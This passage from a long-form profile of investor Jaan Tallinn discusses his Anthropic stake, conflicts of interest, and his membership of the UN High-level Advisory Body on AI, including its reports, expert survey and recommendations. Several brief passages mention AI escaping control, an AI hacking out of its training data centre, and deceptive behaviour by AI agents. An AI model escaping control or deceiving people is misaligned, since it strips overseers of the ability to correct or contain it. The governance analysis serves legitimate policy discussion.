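Judging the criticism requires knowing what would have happened without Anthropic, which is hard to work out. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it stronger, and OpenAI and Google would probably have raced each other regardless. On the other hand, a company with a reputation for caution can recruit talented people who would refuse to work for a reckless one, and it gives its rivals another competitor to beat. Today's models probably arrived somewhat sooner because of Anthropic, but nobody can say how much sooner, or how much of that is due to Tallinn's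 investment.

Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that "Plan A failed," meaning his attempt to steer AI towards safety by investing in it. He was admitting that the investments had not given him the influence he wanted, but not that they had made the danger worse. He also complained of "a dissonance" between lab leaders' private concern and their public efforts to avoid doing anything about it.

Moskovitz went further than Tallinn to separate himself from the profits. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reproduces a New York Times article in which Moskovitz says he and his wife, Cari Tuna, invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. The couple moved their shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not gain personally from selling them, whereas Forbes still counts Tallinn's shares as part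 of his fortune.

### The conflict of interest

In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal ran a profile of Tallinn. Деловые ведомости's *WSJ о Яне Таллинне* (2026) summed it up in a headline saying that he earns billions from a technology he fears. One might suspect that the fear is good for business, and some investors Axios interviewed thought that Anthropic's warnings were useful publicity before a share sale. Others worried that talk of doom might lead the White House to take part of the company.

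The halt Tallinn asks for would probably reduce the value of his Anthropic shares. At $1.75 trillion, the company was worth about 37 times the annual rate of sales it reported in May. Investors pay that much because they expect sales to keep growing for years, with much of the growth coming from models that a halt would stop Anthropic from making. If the halt cut the share price by only a tenth from its first close, Tallinn would lose $1.8 billion, roughly twelve times what he seems to have given away in total.

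His interests could still affect his judgement in less obvious ways. With nine tenths of his wealth in one company, he may find it easier to say that all the labs should stop than to criticise that one for behaving badly. He may also be too ready to believe that its managers mean well. And because a halt would cost him so much money, listeners may take his call for one as proof that he is right, when it is only evidence that he is sincere.

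The organisations he supports have a similar problem. Many of them want governments to restrain frontier AI, but a large part of their income comes from Tallinn, whose fortune now depends on how well a frontier AI company does. If they succeeded, they might have less money for their work. Tallinn could reduce this risk by selling shares, but shareholders who invested before a public offering usually have to wait some months after it to sell.

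He could also give much more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to spend $20–40 million in 2026, which is 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the Anthropic stake's value on its first day of trading. At the fund's 2025 rate of spending, the stake would last about 500 years, though he thinks extinction may be a few years away. His pledge to give a minimum amount ended in 2024, so the rise in Anthropic's shares does not oblige him to give more. Before the listing, he had no plan for spending down his fortune in time.

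## His place on the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed Tallinn to the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which had about a year to recommend how countries should govern AI together. Henshall (2023) wrote in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do* that the Advisory Body would have little power itself, but that its advice could shape a future UN agency for AI.

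### How the Advisory Body worked

The UN proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020. In 2023 it asked governments and the public for nominations, and its call, the United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, let people nominate themselves. The Mozilla Foundation's *Dr. Abeba Birhane Named to UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body* (2023) reports 1,800 nominations from more than 100 countries. Guterres picked 38 members and a secretary.

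The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika of Google. Other members included Mira Murati of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, the digital-rights lawyer Nighat Dad and the Franciscan friar Paolo Benanti. In its announcement, the United Nations introduced Tallinn as a co-founder of CSER, not as an investor in Anthropic. According to the Future of Life Institute, he had previously served on the European Commission's expert group on AI and the Estonian president's academic advisory board.

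According to the *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023), members split into five working groups, on opportunities, risks, norms and values, international institutions, and the compatibility of national rules. They met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore and held more than a hundred discussions online. After the interim report, they consulted more than 500 experts in 18 specialist sessions and received over 250 written submissions.

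Members served in a personal capacity, so Tallinn did not represent Estonia, CSER or FLI. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), presents a majority consensus, and according to its preface, "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Tallinn's name in the list of members therefore shows broad agreement at most, and he may have disagreed with any given paragraph, including the ones about extinction.

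### What Tallinn has said about the role

Tallinn seems never to have explained in public why he accepted his appointment to the Advisory Body, what he argued for in its meetings or what he thought of the result. His only known remarks about it come from an interview with Manifold in the spring of 2024, about halfway through its work. He mentioned it as one of several hopeful signs and added, "we'll see what happens there." He thought it existed because of ChatGPT. In his view, each new AI release uses up some of the time humanity has left but also makes people more determined to act.

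Later in that interview he said he was changing his strategy. He had funded other people's safety research for more than a decade, and he now wanted "more direct action", such as advancing laws on frontier AI. He counted the UN group as part of this change, which is the closest he came to giving a reason for taking part.

He also listed six policies he wanted governments to adopt. The table sets them beside the nearest match in the Advisory Body's two reports.

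| Tallinn's priority in 2024 | Nearest match in the UN reports |
|---|---|
| Train frontier AI only in certified data centres | Not among the recommendations; the final report lists checks on compliance as a task for a possible future agency |
| Speed limits, so that AI cannot run vastly faster than people think | Not among the recommendations |
| Liability laws that put the cost of harm on whoever can most easily prevent it | The interim report mentions liability schemes |
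| Labels on AI output | The final report supports common standards for identifying AI-made images, video and audio |
| Committees with a veto | Not among the recommendations |
| Global off-switches | The interim report lists off-switches among emergency measures; the final report's task list for an agency omits them |

The off-switches are the most striking match. Tallinn described a version in which AI chips work only while they keep receiving signed digital tokens, so the issuer can shut them down by withholding tokens. He took the idea from biologists who make an engineered organism depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. But there is no public evidence connecting him with that line of the interim report, and no basis for judging how much influence he had. Many other people had proposed off-switches, and he was neither a co-chair nor one of the two rapporteurs.

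### Extinction in the two reports

In the December 2023 interim report, members described concern about "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI", including the possibility that it could threaten humanity's existence. They added that people disagree about whether and how to assess such threats. They wrote that they could not rule out that a rogue AI would escape control, or that binding global rules with enforcement would be needed. They also cited the precautionary principle from environmental policy, which holds that uncertainty about a danger does not excuse inaction.

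Nine months later, the UN AI Advisory Body now mentioned extinction mainly as a fear held by others. Its members wrote that some people they met in their consultations expected boundless benefits, while others feared division, unemployment "and even extinction". A footnote cites the Center for AI Safety's statement, which Tallinn had signed. The body did not say which future was more likely and chose to focus on near-term opportunities and risks.

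However, the final report is more specific about what might justify stronger action. It lists three possible triggers: the prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI; systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state; and signs of superintelligence, which members said no system yet showed.

Both reports take a firm position on red lines only for weapons. Members agreed that machines should not choose and attack human targets on their own, and in 2024 they urged governments to finish a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. For AI research, they said only that a red line "may one day be needed". Their examples included human cloning, which Tallinn also cites, and the limits that biologists placed on gene-splicing in 1975. The biologists matched the safety measures for each experiment to its estimated risk and essentially prohibited some experiments that they could not be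 sure of containing.

A rule like that for AI would come close to what Tallinn wants. He told Manifold that governments have experience regulating finished technology, but that nobody has guarantees about what happens inside a training run that lasts for months. He thought the most plausible warning sign was an AI hacking its way out of the data centre where a company was training it. Under the biologists' rule, the company would have to show before training began that this could not happen.

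### The expert survey

The final report includes a survey that seems to show that experts care little about loss of control. UN staff ran it from 13 to 25 May 2024, and 348 people in 68 countries responded. The staff first invited their own contacts and those of the Advisory Body, then added people from under-represented regions. Half the respondents were nationals of Western countries, and 127 said they had technical expertise in training or developing AI.

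The main question was how concerned people were that harms from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread in the next 18 months". Of the respondents, 71 percent were concerned or very concerned. They then rated 14 kinds of harm separately. The highest share, 78 percent, were concerned or very concerned about damage to information, such as disinformation, followed by the use of AI in war by governments (75 percent) and inequality in who owns and controls AI (74 percent).

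Loss of control fell under "unintended autonomous actions by AI systems", which ranked thirteenth of the 14. This category also included deceptive behaviour by AI agents but excluded autonomous weapons. Sixteen percent of respondents were very concerned about it and another 26 percent were concerned. Only accidents caused by interactions between several AI systems, such as a sudden market crash, worried fewer people.

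These answers reveal almost nothing about the experts' views on extinction. The question covered the 18 months ending in November 2025, so someone who expected a catastrophe in 2030 could honestly have answered "not concerned". Respondents also had to decide for themselves how to weigh a likely, limited harm against an unlikely, enormous one. The UN did not draw a random sample of experts, so the percentages describe these 348 people and perhaps their circle.

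Respondents from outside the Western group were more worried about loss of control than Westerners were, although critics often describe fear of runaway AI as a preoccupation of rich countries. Non-Western respondents gave it an average of 3.28 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.95 among Westerners, who ranked it last. This was one of the widest regional gaps in the survey.

### Seven recommendations and no agency

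| Recommendation | What it would do |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Independent experts report every year on AI's abilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties |
| Policy dialogue | Governments and others meet twice a year to compare rules and, if they wish, share serious incidents |
| Standards exchange | Standards bodies, companies and civil society keep a register of definitions and tests and look for gaps |
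| Capacity development network | Linked centres train officials and give researchers access to computing power and data |
| Global fund | Donors pay for computing, data and models in countries that lack them |
| Global data framework | Countries agree on principles for the origin and use of training data |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | A small staff reporting to the Secretary-General supports the other six |

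None of these would stop or limit a training run. While the Advisory Body was drafting them, Tallinn was calling frontier training "completely reckless". The global fund would pay for some training, but members had in mind small and medium-sized models, for example to teach farmers in their own language. A moratorium on frontier models would not affect those.

An international agency with inspectors would be the obvious body to oversee a limit on AI training. The Advisory Body was invited in its terms of reference to recommend the functions, form and timetable of such an agency, but declined. Members wrote that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They preferred to propose what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

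The UN AI Advisory Body also doubted the popular comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Making a nuclear weapon takes particular materials and a well-defined process, and it is expensive and hard to hide. The body expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide. That may hold for finished models, but the largest training runs, as Tallinn argues, use too much energy to hide. The objection is therefore much weaker against an agency that only inspects the largest training runs than against one that tries to police every use of AI.

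Members wrote that if risks grew more serious, governments might later need an agency to set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify that countries kept their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. Until then, they wrote, a group of experts should monitor the risks. But they also warned in the same chapter that AI systems are so fast and opaque that waiting for a threat to emerge could make any response too late.

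In its interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body estimated that enforcement, verification and emergency measures would each take 36 months to set up. Even if governments had begun at once, they would not have finished until December 2026, the month in which Tallinn told the BBC that training had to stop.

### A broad agenda or a narrow one

The Advisory Body had good reasons to spend most of its effort on inequality, rights and development. Discrimination by AI systems, surveillance and disinformation already hurt people. Most countries also have no say in AI policy. Members looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries had joined none of them and only seven countries, all of them rich, had joined every one.

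Those 118 countries matter even to someone who cares only about extinction. According to the rough measure that the Advisory Body used, none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training large models is in a developing country. A government without one could easily suspect that a halt would keep it behind permanently. The founders of the IAEA faced the same suspicion and responded by offering help with nuclear power and medicine to countries that accepted inspections. A fund and a training network could provide the help in a similar bargain over AI.

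The final report gives extinction too little attention. It sorts risks by who is vulnerable to them, which works well for children or migrants but leaves no obvious place for a danger to everybody, and extinction is missing from the resulting list. Ranking dangers by how much they concern people now also obscures their severity. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives, more than almost any other harm in the survey could cause. A sceptic can answer that the 1 percent is a guess, and Tallinn's own estimates have been very wide. But members had accepted in 2023 that uncertainty did not justify inaction.

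The advisory body could have served both agendas by keeping all seven recommendations and adding a plan that stated what evidence would start talks on halting a training run, and who would judge that evidence. Instead it offered "the prospect" of uncontrollable AI as a possible trigger. Tallinn and hundreds of researchers had publicly warned of that prospect more than a year before, so one government could argue that the condition was already met, and another could deny it indefinitely.

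### What the UN did next

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology, in September 2024, within days of the Advisory Body's final report. They promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, the report's first two recommendations, but asked only for options for voluntary financing of the proposed fund. In January 2025 the UN turned its technology envoy's office into an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which does part of what the Advisory Body's members had wanted an AI office to do.

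The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and write an annual summary of the evidence. They may not prescribe policy or cover military uses. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. It had scheduled the Dialogue to meet once a year, in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027, although the Advisory Body had recommended two meetings a year.

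Tallinn does not appear to have a role in either. His Future of Life Institute biography mentioned neither in August 2026, but this is weak evidence because the biography still described him as serving on the Advisory Body two years after its final report.

Tallinn did not mention the UN in his long conversation with Manifold in April 2026, even when discussing treaties. He described world politics on AI as a game with four players: the AI companies, the US government, the Chinese government and the rest of the world. The rest of the world has most of the people and economic resources, he said, but is "asleep at the wheel" because its leaders do not understand that others are deciding their future. He thought treaties would become much easier if those countries were as alarmed about AI as Denmark was by American threats to annex Greenland. On the day of the conversation, people outside the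 United States had started asking him about Anthropic's Mythos model, which he took as a sign that some were waking up.
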